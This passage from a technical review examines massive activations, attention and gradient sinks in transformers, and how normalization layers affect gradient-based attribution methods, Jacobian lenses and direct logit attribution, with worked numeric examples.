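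The deletion does little harm to some other models. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models. Zeroing the massive activations raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 5.13 to 8,977 but left OPT-6.7B's at 10.99. They found no clear indicator of which models the deletion would harm.

Attention sinks can also form without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in normalization. The sink ratio in their results is roughly the share of attention heads with a sink:

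| Normalization | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Pre-norm plus a norm on each branch's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| The same, with attention input norms only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| A bounded function applied to each coordinate separately | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

This leaves the question of why ordinary pre-norm training produces such large values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues note that once a token's normalized vector is nearly constant, further growth adds little to its attention sink. In their experiments, training without weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275 while the sink ratio fell to 33.8%.

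### Gradient sinks

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the backward pass. A head's output at token $t$ is a sum of value vectors $v_s$ weighted by attention $a_{ts}$. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the gradient with respect to the value of token $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t .$$

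The attention weights that carry a token's value forward to later tokens also carry those tokens' gradients back to it. Suppose 1,000 later tokens each put half of their attention on the first token. If their gradients are identical, the first token receives 500 times the gradient of a single later token. If their gradients are equally large but point in unrelated directions, it receives a gradient about 16 times as large as a single token's.

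The general result covers cases between these two. Assume that each gradient is a shared mean $\mu$ plus noise, with expected squared length at most $\sigma^2$ and an expected dot product of at most $\rho$ in magnitude between the noise of any two tokens. Let $M_s$ be the total attention that token $s$ receives and $S_s$ the sum of the squared attention weights. Then

$$M_s^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2\;\le\;\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L\rVert^2\;\le\; M_s^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sigma^2S_s+\rho\,(M_s^2-S_s).$$

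The lower bound guarantees a large gradient only if the later tokens' gradients have a common component, which is a modelling assumption.

Chen, Lin and Yao tested the prediction on models they had trained, with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, and on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. At the normalized input of each attention branch, they divided the first token's gradient norm by the average over the next 31 tokens. The median ratio over layers was typically between 10 and 100. They call this concentration of gradient on the first token a gradient sink. Most of the excess came through the values and a smaller part through the keys. The first token's query gradient is exactly zero because the token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever its query is.

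They then followed the gradient through the attention branch and its RMSNorm. Let $g_1$ be the gradient in the stream just after the branch's output joins it, $g_2$ the gradient at the branch's normalized input, and $g_3=J_{\mathrm{RMS}}^\top g_2$ the part that returns to the stream. They measured three ratios:

- $\lVert g_2\rVert/\lVert g_1\rVert$, the amplification inside the branch, was most extreme at first tokens with massive activations.
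- $\lVert g_3\rVert/\lVert g_2\rVert$, the compression by RMSNorm, fell steadily as the norm of the stream vector rose.
- $\lVert g_1+g_3\rVert/\lVert g_1\rVert$, the net change in the stream's gradient, stayed close to 1 in most layers.

Amplification was thus strongest where compression was also strongest. In the MLP branches, the first token's amplification stood out less, but compression followed the vector's norm just as closely. Qwen3-8B fitted the pattern less well than the other pretrained models.

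The compression result is close to a consequence of the inverse scale in the RMSNorm Jacobian, whose norm is at most $\gamma_{\max}/r$ at a token with scale $r$. To guarantee that the returning gradient stays below a target $\tau$, it is therefore enough that

$$r\ge\frac{\gamma_{\max}\lVert g_2\rVert}{\tau}.$$

When a gradient is 50 times larger, the scale must also be 50 times larger to keep the gradients in the stream stable. Chen, Lin and Yao propose that massive activations supply this larger scale. The measurements show that massive activations have this stabilizing effect, but not that training produces them for that reason.

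### V-scale and the backward-only control

To test the causal claim, Chen, Lin and Yao gave the network another way to weaken the first token's gradient. Their modification, V-scale, replaces each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat v=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v .$$

Each head in each layer learns its own constant $C$, which starts at the typical squared length of a value vector. V-scale leaves long value vectors almost unchanged and shrinks short ones, along with the gradients that pass back through them. If $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is one hundredth of $C$, the Jacobian multiplies a gradient by about 0.03 along $v$ and 0.01 in every other direction. Sink tokens usually have unusually short value vectors, so V-scale acts mostly on them. It doesn't change queries or keys, so it doesn't directly alter the attention weights.

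In models with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale cut the median gradient-sink ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. Attention sinks remained, and in several layers they were slightly stronger. The first token's norm dropped clearly in both the residual stream and the MLP outputs, and the same happened in models with 1 billion parameters. The paper plots these norms but doesn't give figures for the reduction.

A compression test measures this indirectly. The researchers stored the 1-billion-parameter models' weights and activations as 8-bit numbers, with a single fixed range for each layer's activations. One huge value stretches that range and leaves little precision for the rest. On a task that requires finding one of several facts in a 2,048-token text, the baseline's accuracy fell from 65% to 3%, while the V-scale model's fell from 72% to 56%. Before compression, the two models had nearly equal perplexity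 on Wikipedia text (22.84 and 22.83).

V-scale also shrinks short value vectors in the forward pass, which could explain the result. The backward-only control removes this possibility by leaving every value unchanged in the forward pass and applying the V-scale Jacobian only to the gradients, with $C$ fixed. In the 0.3-billion-parameter model, this control reduced the massive activations about as much as V-scale had, and substantial attention sinks remained.

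### Comparing the two explanations

The forward-pass studies explain how a trained model produces massive activations and how it uses them, while the gradient account concerns why training makes them so large. The two accounts can both be true. The backward-only control is the best evidence that the forward pass doesn't fully explain massive activations, because the control model computes the same function of its weights as the baseline but learns weights that produce much smaller activations.

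However, the control doesn't isolate the proposed cause, because it changes both the gradient that reaches the first token's stream vector and the updates to the value matrices and to everything before them. The experiments also cover only dense Llama-like models with up to 1 billion parameters.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues report a result that fits the gradient account poorly. When they computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell from 46% to 13%, but the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 38,470. If massive activations are a response to the gradients that accumulate at sinks, weaker sinks should have produced smaller activations. The account could still be correct if many heads still gave the first token moderate attention, since thousands of small contributions can add up to a large gradient. The study did not measure gradients, so whether this happened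 is unknown.

It is also unclear how training would produce the larger norms, since gradient descent reduces the loss and shrinking a gradient does not in itself do so. One possible explanation is the projection, which makes the gradient that RMSNorm returns perpendicular to the token's vector. A step perpendicular to a vector always lengthens it, so large gradients could lengthen the first token's vector until the inverse scale had weakened them. This argument is only suggestive, because training updates the weights, not the stream vector itself. The larger activations in the run without weight decay are consistent with this explanation.

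The forward-pass explanation has more direct support for outlier dimensions. Qiu and colleagues used gated attention, which multiplies the attention output by learned input-dependent factors, to weaken the attention sinks and massive activations in a 2-billion-parameter model. Limiting every residual stream value to 10 then still raised the final loss slightly, by 0.003. Adding a similar gate after each RMSNorm reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and lowered the loss by 0.006. Models seem to use outlier dimensions for rescaling and to rely on them less when they have another way to rescale.

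The studies report conflicting results from removing normalization. Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced it with a bounded function of each coordinate and lost no performance. When Qiu and colleagues tried a similar replacement, it trained stably only at a learning rate of 0.0005 and ended with a loss of 2.22, against 1.96 for the baseline. The baseline's learning rate was almost nine times higher, which may explain part of the gap.

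### Tokens with unusually small norms

The inverse scale amplifies changes to a short vector, as happens in OLMo 2 at the norms on the MLP outputs. Patil and colleagues measured these outputs in five late layers on a short text. The root mean square averaged between 0.89 and 2.66, depending on the layer, but the smallest values were between 0.084 and 0.101, including at the marker that opens the text. Dividing by 0.084 amplifies a gradient 12 times. The gains in these layers average 0.25 to 0.39, so the net factor for a typical coordinate is closer to 3 or 4. This net factor is still 10 to 28 times the one at an average scale in the same layer.

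Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Normalizing the branch outputs limits how much any MLP can add to the stream, which probably explains their absence. The opening marker is still unusual in this model, but its unusual feature is a very small vector inside a branch.

Patil and colleagues set a minimum of 0.5 on the scale, which weakens the projection, as a large $\varepsilon$ does. At a scale of 0.084, their formula removes only about 3% of the radial part of a gradient, so the result is not the layer's true derivative.

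### Reading gradients at outliers

The apparent importance of the first token depends on where a researcher takes the gradient. At the normalized input of an attention branch, the first token's gradient is typically 10 to 100 times as large as its neighbours'. At a ratio of 40, it supplies 56% of the summed gradient norm over the first 32 tokens, so an average over those tokens mostly reflects the first. Passing the gradient back through RMSNorm into the residual stream removes much of this excess.

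Gradients in the stream have a different problem because they measure the response to a change of one unit. In the example at the start of this section, one unit is the full size of an ordinary coordinate but only 0.3% of the outlier. Multiplying each token's gradient by the token's scale makes gradients comparable across vectors of different lengths. It also corrects for short vectors, where the gradient is large but the linear approximation holds only for very small changes. For a single coordinate, a natural unit is how much it varies between texts. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest massive activation has a standard deviation of 141 around a mean of 2,557, compared with 0.3 for a coordinate of median size.

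Even a rescaled gradient is a poor guide to the effect of removing a massive activation. In LLaMA2-7B, fixing these activations at their averages did no harm, but setting them to zero destroyed the model. A small gradient is compatible with both results, because it describes only changes as small as the first intervention. Zeroing changes the token's scale by a factor of around 100, and no derivative taken at the original vector can predict its effect.

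## Gradient-based attribution through a normalization layer

A gradient gives the response to a small change. Attribution methods start from a different question, which is how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The simplest method, gradient times input, multiplies each input coordinate by the derivative of the output with respect to it. For a scalar output $f$, such as one logit, coordinate $i$ receives the attribution

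$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

If $f$ is a weighted sum of the inputs, then the attribution $R_i$ is the term that coordinate $i$ adds, and the attributions sum to $f$, a property called conservation or completeness. Researchers want this property for nonlinear models too, because it lets them read each attribution as a share of the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods that pass a quantity called relevance backwards from the output. Conservation must hold at every layer, so the total relevance at a layer's inputs must equal the total at its outputs.

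### Why the attributions cancel

Let a layer map $x$ to $y$ with Jacobian $J(x)$, and let $g$ be the gradient of $f$ with respect to $y$. The outputs have total relevance $y^\top g$. The gradient with respect to $x$ is $J(x)^\top g$, so the inputs have total relevance $x^\top J(x)^\top g=(J(x)x)^\top g$. The two totals agree for every $g$ only if $J(x)x=y$.

With $\varepsilon=0$, rescaling the input of a normalization layer doesn't change its output, so its derivative along $x$ is zero:

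$$J(x)\,x=0.$$

The input attributions therefore sum to zero, whatever the rest of the network does with the layer's output.

By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, if multiplying the input by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^k$, then $J(x)x=k\,y$. Linear maps and ReLUs without biases have $k=1$ and conserve relevance. The product of two linear branches has $k=2$, so gradient times input gives twice its output. Normalization has $k=0$, so its gradient-times-input attributions sum to zero.

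With $\varepsilon$ restored, LayerNorm still removes the mean part of $x$ but lets through a fraction $\varepsilon/(s+\varepsilon)$ of the radial part, where $s$ is the variance. At unit gain, therefore,

$$J(x)\,x=\frac{\varepsilon}{s+\varepsilon}\,n,$$

where $n$ is the output before the gain and bias. A gain multiplies both sides coordinate by coordinate. For the running example $x=(3,1,-1,1)$, with $s=2$ and PyTorch's default $\varepsilon$, the layer passes on five millionths of the relevance.

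The first LayerNorm output for this $x$ is 1.414. With $\varepsilon=0$, the full and frozen-scale Jacobians attribute it to the four coordinates as follows:

| | $x_1=3$ | $x_2=1$ | $x_3=-1$ | $x_4=1$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Jacobian | 0.530 | −0.177 | −0.177 | −0.177 | 0 |
| Frozen-scale Jacobian | 1.591 | −0.177 | 0.177 | −0.177 | 1.414 |

The frozen-scale layer is linear, so its attributions sum to the output. Freezing the scale also triples the first attribution and reverses the sign of the third, because the two Jacobians differ by a rank-one term that affects the coordinates unequally.

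In a pre-norm transformer, the skip path carries some relevance around each normalization, so the attributions do not all vanish. They do obey a strange constraint. Let $b_l$ be the output of branch $l$ and $g_l$ the gradient at the stream vector $x_l$, with all dot products summed over tokens. The path through the branch contributes nothing to $x_l^\top g_l$, because it passes through a normalization. This leaves $x_l^\top g_l=x_l^\top g_{l+1}$, and since $x_{l+1}=x_l+b_l$,

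$$x_l^\top g_l=x_{l+1}^\top g_{l+1}-b_l^\top g_{l+1}.$$

The final normalization makes the total zero at the top of the stream. Adding up the differences gives the total at the embeddings:

$$x_0^\top g_0=-\sum_l b_l^\top g_{l+1}.$$

The more the branches support an output, the more negative the total attribution to the input becomes, even if the branches computed everything from that input. Suppose the vector in the example is the sum of an input embedding $(0,1,-1,1)$ and a branch output $(3,0,0,0)$. The branch output has an attribution of 0.530, so the embedding's total attribution is −0.530.

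### Holding the scale constant

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified this problem and proposed the standard remedy. They treated gradient times input as an LRP rule and checked which parts of a transformer conserve relevance. Attention heads fail when the attention scores are correlated with the token vectors that the head averages. LayerNorm always fails, by the factor $\varepsilon/(s+\varepsilon)$ derived above. (Their text takes the mean and variance over a channel instead of over one token's coordinates, but the algebra is the same.)

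Their remedy treats the scale as a constant during the backward pass. The layer then reduces to the centring matrix $P$ times a constant, and the usual LRP rule for linear layers gives

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,P_{ij}}{\sum_{k}x_{k}\,P_{kj}}\,R(y_j).$$

The constant cancels from the fraction. The rule needs no separate implementation in code, because stopping the gradient through the scale and then computing ordinary gradient times input gives the same result. This is the operation Everett used to separate rescaling from projection, with centring added. Ali and colleagues similarly hold the attention weights constant.

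Ali and colleagues tested conservation on a sentiment classifier and on a graph transformer that recognizes handwritten digits. With both rules, the attributions summed to nearly the model's output, and the paper attributes the small gaps to biases. With plain gradient times input, the sums were not close to the output, and on the digit model they were almost anticorrelated with it. The identity for pre-norm models predicts such a reversal when the branches support the answer, but the paper does not investigate the cause.

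To test whether the attributions identify the important inputs, they started with a text of only unknown-word tokens and restored the real words in order of attribution. A good ranking raises the probability of the correct class early, which gives a large area under the curve. For graphs, they added nodes in the same way. Averaged over their nine datasets, the area was 0.728 for plain gradient times input, 0.737 with the attention rule, 0.777 with the normalization rule and 0.783 with both. The normalization rule alone gave almost 90% of the gain from using both rules.

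A second test removed the least relevant inputs first and measured how far the logits moved. The normalization rule did better than the attention rule on all nine datasets. The attention rule alone was slightly worse than no rule on three of them.

### How much the normalization rule contributes

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, extended the approach to a wider set of operations in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They use a version of conservation that gives biases their own attributions:

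$$f(x)=J_x f\,x+\sum_i J_{b_i}f\,b_i .$$

They prove that sums and compositions of functions with this property also have it, so it is enough to repair each operation separately. They hold the normalization scale, the attention weights and the gates of activation functions constant. Where an MLP multiplies two branches, they halve the gradient through each, which corrects the double counting at $k=2$.

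The repairs improved every gradient-based method they tried, on average across seven models. Their main measure was how quickly accuracy fell as they removed patches from most to least influential, and higher scores are better. The score for gradient times input rose from 30.7 to 45.1, compared with 25.4 for removing patches in random order. The score for FullGrad+, which adds up gradient times input at every layer and includes the biases, rose from 40.6 to 64.2.

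For one model, EVA2-S, Mehri and colleagues removed the rules from FullGrad+ in turn. The last column measures how well the attributions match the outline of the object:

| Rules left out | Deletion score | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Attention | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| Normalization | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| Attention and normalization | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Products of two MLP branches | 67.0 | 71.1 |
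| All | 48.0 | 51.5 |

Leaving out the normalization rule worsens the deletion result by 21.8 points, nearly as much as leaving out all the rules. Mehri and colleagues conclude that normalization is the most important factor. But the table also shows that the rules interact, because leaving out the normalization rule worsens the result by only 4.0 points when the attention rule is also missing. On segmentation, the normalization rule adds 6 to 7 points with or without the attention rule, about as much as the attention rule adds. The normalization rule clearly helps, but its share of the gain can't be given as a single percentage.

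Holding the scale constant doesn't by itself make a whole network conserve relevance either. The average gap between the model's output and the sum of the attributions was zero for the full set of rules and 216 for the method of Ali and colleagues. Most of that average comes from EVA2-S, where the gap was 1,233. The likely reason is repeated double counting, because this model multiplies MLP branches together.

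### Integrated gradients from a zero baseline

Integrated gradients is a popular alternative that should conserve relevance without any special rules. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input. With a baseline of zero,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=x_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\,d\alpha .$$

The attributions sum to $f(x)-f(0)$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. LayerNorm with unit gain and no bias has $N(0)=0$, so its exact attributions sum to the output.

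This seems to contradict the result that gradient times input gives almost nothing at any point with a variance well above $\varepsilon$. The resolution is that nearly all of the integral comes from a tiny part of the path. At the point $\alpha x$, the layer's contribution to the integral is

$$J(\alpha x)\,x=\frac{\varepsilon}{(\alpha^2s+\varepsilon)^{3/2}}\,Px .$$

The gradient along the path is very large near $\alpha=0$ and falls off rapidly once $\alpha$ exceeds $\sqrt{\varepsilon/s}$, which is 0.0022 in the running example. In that example, the first 0.5% of the path supplies 90% of the output, and the first 1.6% supplies 99%.

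Software replaces the integral with a sum over a fixed number of steps. Mehri and colleagues used 50. If each step uses the gradient at its far end, the first evaluation is at $\alpha=0.02$, past the region that contributes almost all of the integral, and the sum recovers 1.5% of the output. A thousand steps would recover 78% and ten thousand 98%. Using the near end instead puts the first evaluation exactly on the spike at zero, and the sum comes out nine times too large. Mehri and colleagues prove that with any fixed number of evaluation points after zero, the sum vanishes as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

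The calculation is exact only for a normalization that acts directly on the scaled input. Deeper in a network, biases usually keep the stream away from zero even when the input is zero, which spreads the contribution over more of the path. A nonzero baseline can avoid the spike if the path stays away from vectors with almost no variance.

Across the seven models, 50-step integrated gradients nevertheless performed poorly, scoring 32.1 on the deletion test, barely above the 30.7 of gradient times input. Its attributions missed the model's output by 6.2 on average, against 8.3 for gradient times input. Repairing the gradients gave a deletion score of 45.1 with one backward pass instead of 50.

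### Conservation failures that leave a plausible map

An attribution map can highlight the right object even when its attributions don't sum to the logit. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026) showed this by applying AttnLRP to vision transformers that merge patches or use other forms of attention. AttnLRP is an LRP method with rules for the inside of a standard transformer block, but these models contain additional kinds of layer. On EfficientViT-B2, the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object in 93% of images, although the attributions summed to zero. On Swin-B, it did so in 98% of images, although the attributions summed to three times the logit.

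One cause is a normalization layer that still runs its original code. Researchers usually install the constant-scale rule by replacing the code of a normalization class, but this misses subclasses that the model library defines with their own code. A single missed layer on the path makes the total attribution zero without raising an error. HiLRP therefore checks every normalization during the forward pass and stops if one runs its original code. Any other scale-invariant operation also needs its scale held constant. For example, Nishankar and colleagues had to hold the lengths of two image embeddings constant when they attributed the cosine similarity between them.

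With rules for all the layers, HiLRP kept the total between 0.13 and 0.77 of the logit on five such models. The remaining gap arises mainly from a rule for convolutions that favours positive weights. Nishankar and colleagues also compared the maps with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an image segment over many orderings of the segments. HiLRP's rank correlation with the Shapley values was 0.53 on Swin-T and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2, compared with 0.19 and 0.28 for integrated gradients. HiLRP changes many rules at once, so these gains do not isolate the effect of the normalization rule.

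Better conservation does not always bring better localization. In one comparison, AttnLRP's rule for attention weights retained only 0.29 of the relevance, while holding the weights constant retained 0.82. Yet AttnLRP's rule located objects better on the standard ViT-B. Conservation tests whether the relevance scores can be read as shares of the output, which is unnecessary if a map is used only to rank the inputs.

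### Linear maps of whole networks

A network in which every operation satisfies $J(x)x=y$ has the same property as a whole. Golden, in an online comment, describes the simplest case, a deep network made only of ReLUs and linear or convolutional layers without biases. Its Jacobian at an input reconstructs the output exactly:

$$f(x)=J(x)\,x .$$

The matrix $J(x)$ describes the whole computation at the input $x$ as one linear map. Here it is also the true derivative, because each ReLU either passes its input unchanged or blocks it, and a small enough change to $x$ doesn't switch any of them.

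For a transformer, the composition theorem of Mehri and colleagues implies that treating the scales, attention weights and gates as constants, and halving the gradients through products of branches, gives a matrix $A(x)$ that satisfies $f(x)=A(x)\,x$ plus the contributions of the biases. This reconstruction is exact only at the input that supplied the constants, and $A(x)$ is no longer the model's derivative. For the single LayerNorm in the running example, $A(x)=P/\sqrt2$ gives the correct output at $(3,1,-1,1)$. Applying the same matrix to $(4,1,-1,1)$ makes every coordinate 26% too large in magnitude, because the true scale there is larger than $\sqrt2$.

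### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens gives up exactness at one input to find a map that is informative across many. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their aim was to find the words that a vector in the middle of a model disposes it to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, they average the Jacobian from the stream at that layer to the stream at the final layer:

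$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average runs over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, source positions $t$, and positions $t' \ge t$. To read a vector $h_\ell$, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's final normalization and unembedding, which gives a ranked list of words. The older logit lens skips the multiplication and so assumes that every layer represents words the same way the last one does.

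This procedure involves two kinds of normalization scale, which the lens treats differently. The derivative is taken through the normalizations between layer $\ell$ and the final layer. The published pseudocode uses ordinary automatic differentiation, and the only frozen variant that Gurnee and colleagues describe holds the attention patterns fixed. The lens therefore almost certainly uses the full Jacobian of these normalizations, including the projection.

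The lens applies the final normalization outside the derivative, to $J_\ell h_\ell$, with a scale computed from that vector. Dividing by this scale changes the probabilities of the words but not their ranking. *REVEAL* (2026), which applies the lens to AI agents, points out that the order of operations matters. The derivative of the final normalization varies with the context, so averaging the Jacobians of the stream is different from averaging the derivatives of the logits. Averaging the derivatives of the logits would apply a different projection and inverse scale in each context.

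The identity $J(x)x=0$ has a consequence for the normalizations inside the derivative. Suppose a researcher applied the Jacobian from a single context to that context's own vector $h$. The next block would give

$$(I+J_F\,J_N)\,h=h,$$

so nothing that the next branch computes from $h$ would appear in the result. Later branches would respond, because by then the stream points in a different direction. If the scale were frozen, the next block would give $h+J_F\,n$ instead, where $n$ is the normalized vector after the gain and before the bias. Averaging over contexts weakens the cancellation, since a vector from one text is not exactly radial in another. It probably doesn't remove it entirely, because the vectors at a given layer often share large components, such as outlier dimensions.

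This might help explain why the lens gives mostly unreadable results in roughly the first third of a model. *R-lens: Making J-lens More Faithful on Early Layers* tests a modified version, the R-lens, which uses the same averaging but freezes the MLP gates and the scales of the RMSNorms applied to the residual stream. It also halves the gradients where two MLP branches are multiplied together. It leaves attention and the norms on queries and keys unchanged.

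The tests used prompts that require an unstated intermediate idea, such as Mars in a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, and measured how often that idea appeared among the ten highest-ranked words. The R-lens did no better than the original lens on the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. It did better on all the others, and its advantage grew with model size, up to the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the original.

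On 30 two-step questions, deleting the R-lens direction for the intermediate idea also generally reduced accuracy more than deleting the direction from either of the other lenses. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the deletion covered only the first half of the layers.

These results fit the cancellation argument but don't establish it, because the R-lens also changes the MLP gradients and the post doesn't test the normalization rule alone. The J++-lens, a later version, has the same limitation. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes it as using an LRP backward pass to keep noise from compounding through normalizations and gated MLPs. The lens also averages the Jacobians within eight clusters of similar vectors and fits a weight for each cluster, so any of these changes could have contributed to its improvement.

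Petrowitsch and colleagues also note that the reference code for the original lens skips the first 16 positions of each text because those positions act as attention sinks and have unusual statistics.

### Explaining an output and predicting a change

The main objection to all these methods is that a frozen-scale map misstates the model's sensitivity. For instance, it wrongly predicts that a longer input vector gives a larger output. This error matters for some questions. Jaca and colleagues, who studied how small disturbances grow inside a reasoning model, credit part of normalization's damping effect to the projection, which removes the radial component of a disturbance. Freezing the scale would keep that component, so the analysis would overstate the growth.

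The reply is that attribution divides up an output the model has already produced, using the scale it actually used, whereas the derivative describes how the output would respond to small changes in the input. A total of zero correctly describes the output's response to a longer input vector, but it does not explain where the output came from.

This reply justifies using a frozen scale, but it doesn't make the resulting attributions unique. Adding 10 to every coordinate of the example leaves the LayerNorm output unchanged, yet the frozen-scale attributions for the first output become $(6.894,\,-1.945,\,-1.591,\,-1.945)$, which still sum to 1.414. Centring the vector before dividing up the output gives $(1.414,0,0,0)$, which has the same sum. Conservation fixes only the total, so a researcher still has to choose which vector's components to attribute the output to.

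The distinction also becomes less clear when researchers evaluate attributions by deleting inputs, because a deletion is a change, and usually one too large for either Jacobian to predict reliably. In the running example, setting the first coordinate to zero lowers the first output by 1.72. The frozen-scale attribution of 1.59 is close, while the full Jacobian's 0.53 is far too small. Setting the third coordinate to zero raises the output by 0.19. In this case the full Jacobian's −0.18 is nearly right, and the frozen-scale attribution has the wrong sign. Conservation alone therefore does not guarantee that freezing the scale improves results in deletion tests, and the gains are an empirical result about the inputs and models tested.

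## Estimating the effect of one component on the output

Interpretability researchers often delete or replace an intermediate result, such as the vector an attention head or MLP adds to the residual stream, to find out how much the output depended on it. These changes are often large, and estimates of their effect from either the frozen-scale or the full Jacobian can then be badly wrong.

### Direct effect and direct logit attribution

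Let $x$ be the final stream vector, $c$ the part of it that one component wrote, and $N$ the final normalization. The direct effect of the component is

$$\mathrm{DE}(c)=W_U\,N(x)-W_U\,N(x-c).$$

All other components keep their original outputs, so only the final normalization and the unembedding respond to the deletion. Direct logit attribution keeps the scale from the original run as well:

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c)=W_U\Big(\gamma\odot\frac{Pc}{\sigma(x)}\Big),$$

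without $P$ for RMSNorm. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a study of a model trained on the board game Othello, describes this constant scale as a widely applied trick. With one scale for every piece of the stream, the attributions add up to the logits (apart from a constant due to biases), which direct effects generally don't.

Subtracting one definition from the other gives the exact error:

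$$\mathrm{DLA}(c)-\mathrm{DE}(c)=\Big(1-\frac{\sigma(x-c)}{\sigma(x)}\Big)\,z(x-c),$$

where $z(x-c)$ is the vector of logits after the deletion, again without the constant. The error is the fraction by which the deletion lowers the scale, multiplied by the logit that remains. If deleting a head lowers the scale by 1% and the remaining logit is 30, direct logit attribution comes out 0.3 too high, even if the head's true direct effect is only 0.1.

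Computing the direct effect exactly is cheap, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP*. With tildes for centred vectors, the new scale follows from two dot products:

$$\sigma(x-c)^2=\sigma(x)^2-\frac{2\,\tilde x^\top\tilde c-\lVert\tilde c\rVert^2}{d}.$$

The better reason to use direct logit attribution is therefore that its results add up.

### A two-coordinate example

Take RMSNorm with unit gain and drop the factor $\sqrt d$, so that the layer divides a vector by its length. The stream is $(3,4)$, with length 5, and the output is $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Deleting the component $(0,4)$ leaves $(3,0)$, which the layer turns into $(1,0)$. The first row of the table compares the true effect (the output before the change minus the output after it) with the two linear estimates:

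| Change to the stream $(3,4)$ | True effect | Frozen scale | Full Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete $(0,4)$ | $(-0.4,\,0.8)$ | $(0,\,0.8)$ | $(-0.384,\,0.288)$ |
| Delete $(1.5,2)$, which is parallel to the stream | $(0,\,0)$ | $(0.3,\,0.4)$ | $(0,\,0)$ |
| Replace $(0,4)$ with $(0,3.5)$ | $(-0.051,\,0.041)$ | $(0,\,0.1)$ | $(-0.048,\,0.036)$ |

When all of $(0,4)$ is deleted, the frozen-scale estimate is exactly right in the second coordinate. The component supplied everything in that coordinate, so deleting it leaves zero, and zero divided by any scale is still zero. The estimate is wrong in the first coordinate because it leaves out the component's only effect there, which was to raise the scale from 3 to 5 and so lower the output from 1 to 0.6.

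The full Jacobian includes this influence. Its estimate is close in the first coordinate but only about a third of the true effect in the second, because it uses the slope at the starting point for the whole deletion. As the component shrinks from full strength to zero, the slope in the second coordinate rises from 0.288 to 1.333 and averages 0.8. The slope in the first coordinate goes from −0.384 to about −0.51 and then to 0. Its average happens to be −0.4, close to the starting slope, so the good agreement there is partly luck.

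Errors in individual coordinates can add up to a large error in a logit. For a word whose readout vector is $(1,1)$, the component actually adds 0.4 to the logit. The frozen-scale estimate is 0.8, and the full-Jacobian estimate is −0.096, which has the wrong sign.

In the second row, the component is half of the stream. Deleting it shortens the stream without changing its direction, so the output stays the same, yet direct logit attribution assigns the component half of every logit. In the third row, the component is the same as in the first, but the change to it is small. Here the full Jacobian is accurate, and the frozen-scale estimate is more than twice the true value in the second coordinate. The better approximation therefore depends on the size and direction of the change.

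### Measured errors in language models

Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the direct effect of every attention head in unmodified GPT-2 Small, measuring effects on the logit of the correct next token over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The mean absolute error of direct logit attribution was 49% of the mean absolute direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the error was 58% (39% to 75%). The intervals overlap too much to show that fine-tuning made the approximation worse.

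They divided one average by the other because they saw no consistent proportion between the error and the effect in individual samples. The error formula explains why, since the error depends on the remaining logit and the change in scale, neither of which is proportional to the head's own effect. The formula also suggests that 49% is too high for many uses. Researchers often study the difference between two logits, which determines the relative probability of two words. The error in that difference is proportional to the remaining difference, which is usually much smaller than the logits.

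An earlier comparison in GPT-2 was more favourable. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied how the model completes a span of years with a later year. Its main results came from reading component outputs directly through the unembedding. It then repeated the analysis for individual neurons in one late MLP by altering each neuron's direct path to the logits and measuring the change. The two methods gave essentially the same pattern and differed only in magnitude.

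Magnitude errors can still change which component looks most important. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) treats the final rescaling as roughly constant across heads at any one generation step, so it changes the sizes of their scores but not their ranking. This is true when every head shares one frozen scale, but recomputing the scale for each deletion can reverse the ranking. If the readout vector in the two-coordinate example is $(1.2,1)$, direct logit attribution gives the components $(0,4)$ and $(3,0)$ scores of 0.80 and 0.72, but their direct effects are 0.32 and 0.52. Single heads in a large model usually change the scale much less than these components, so reversals should mostly affect heads with similar scores.

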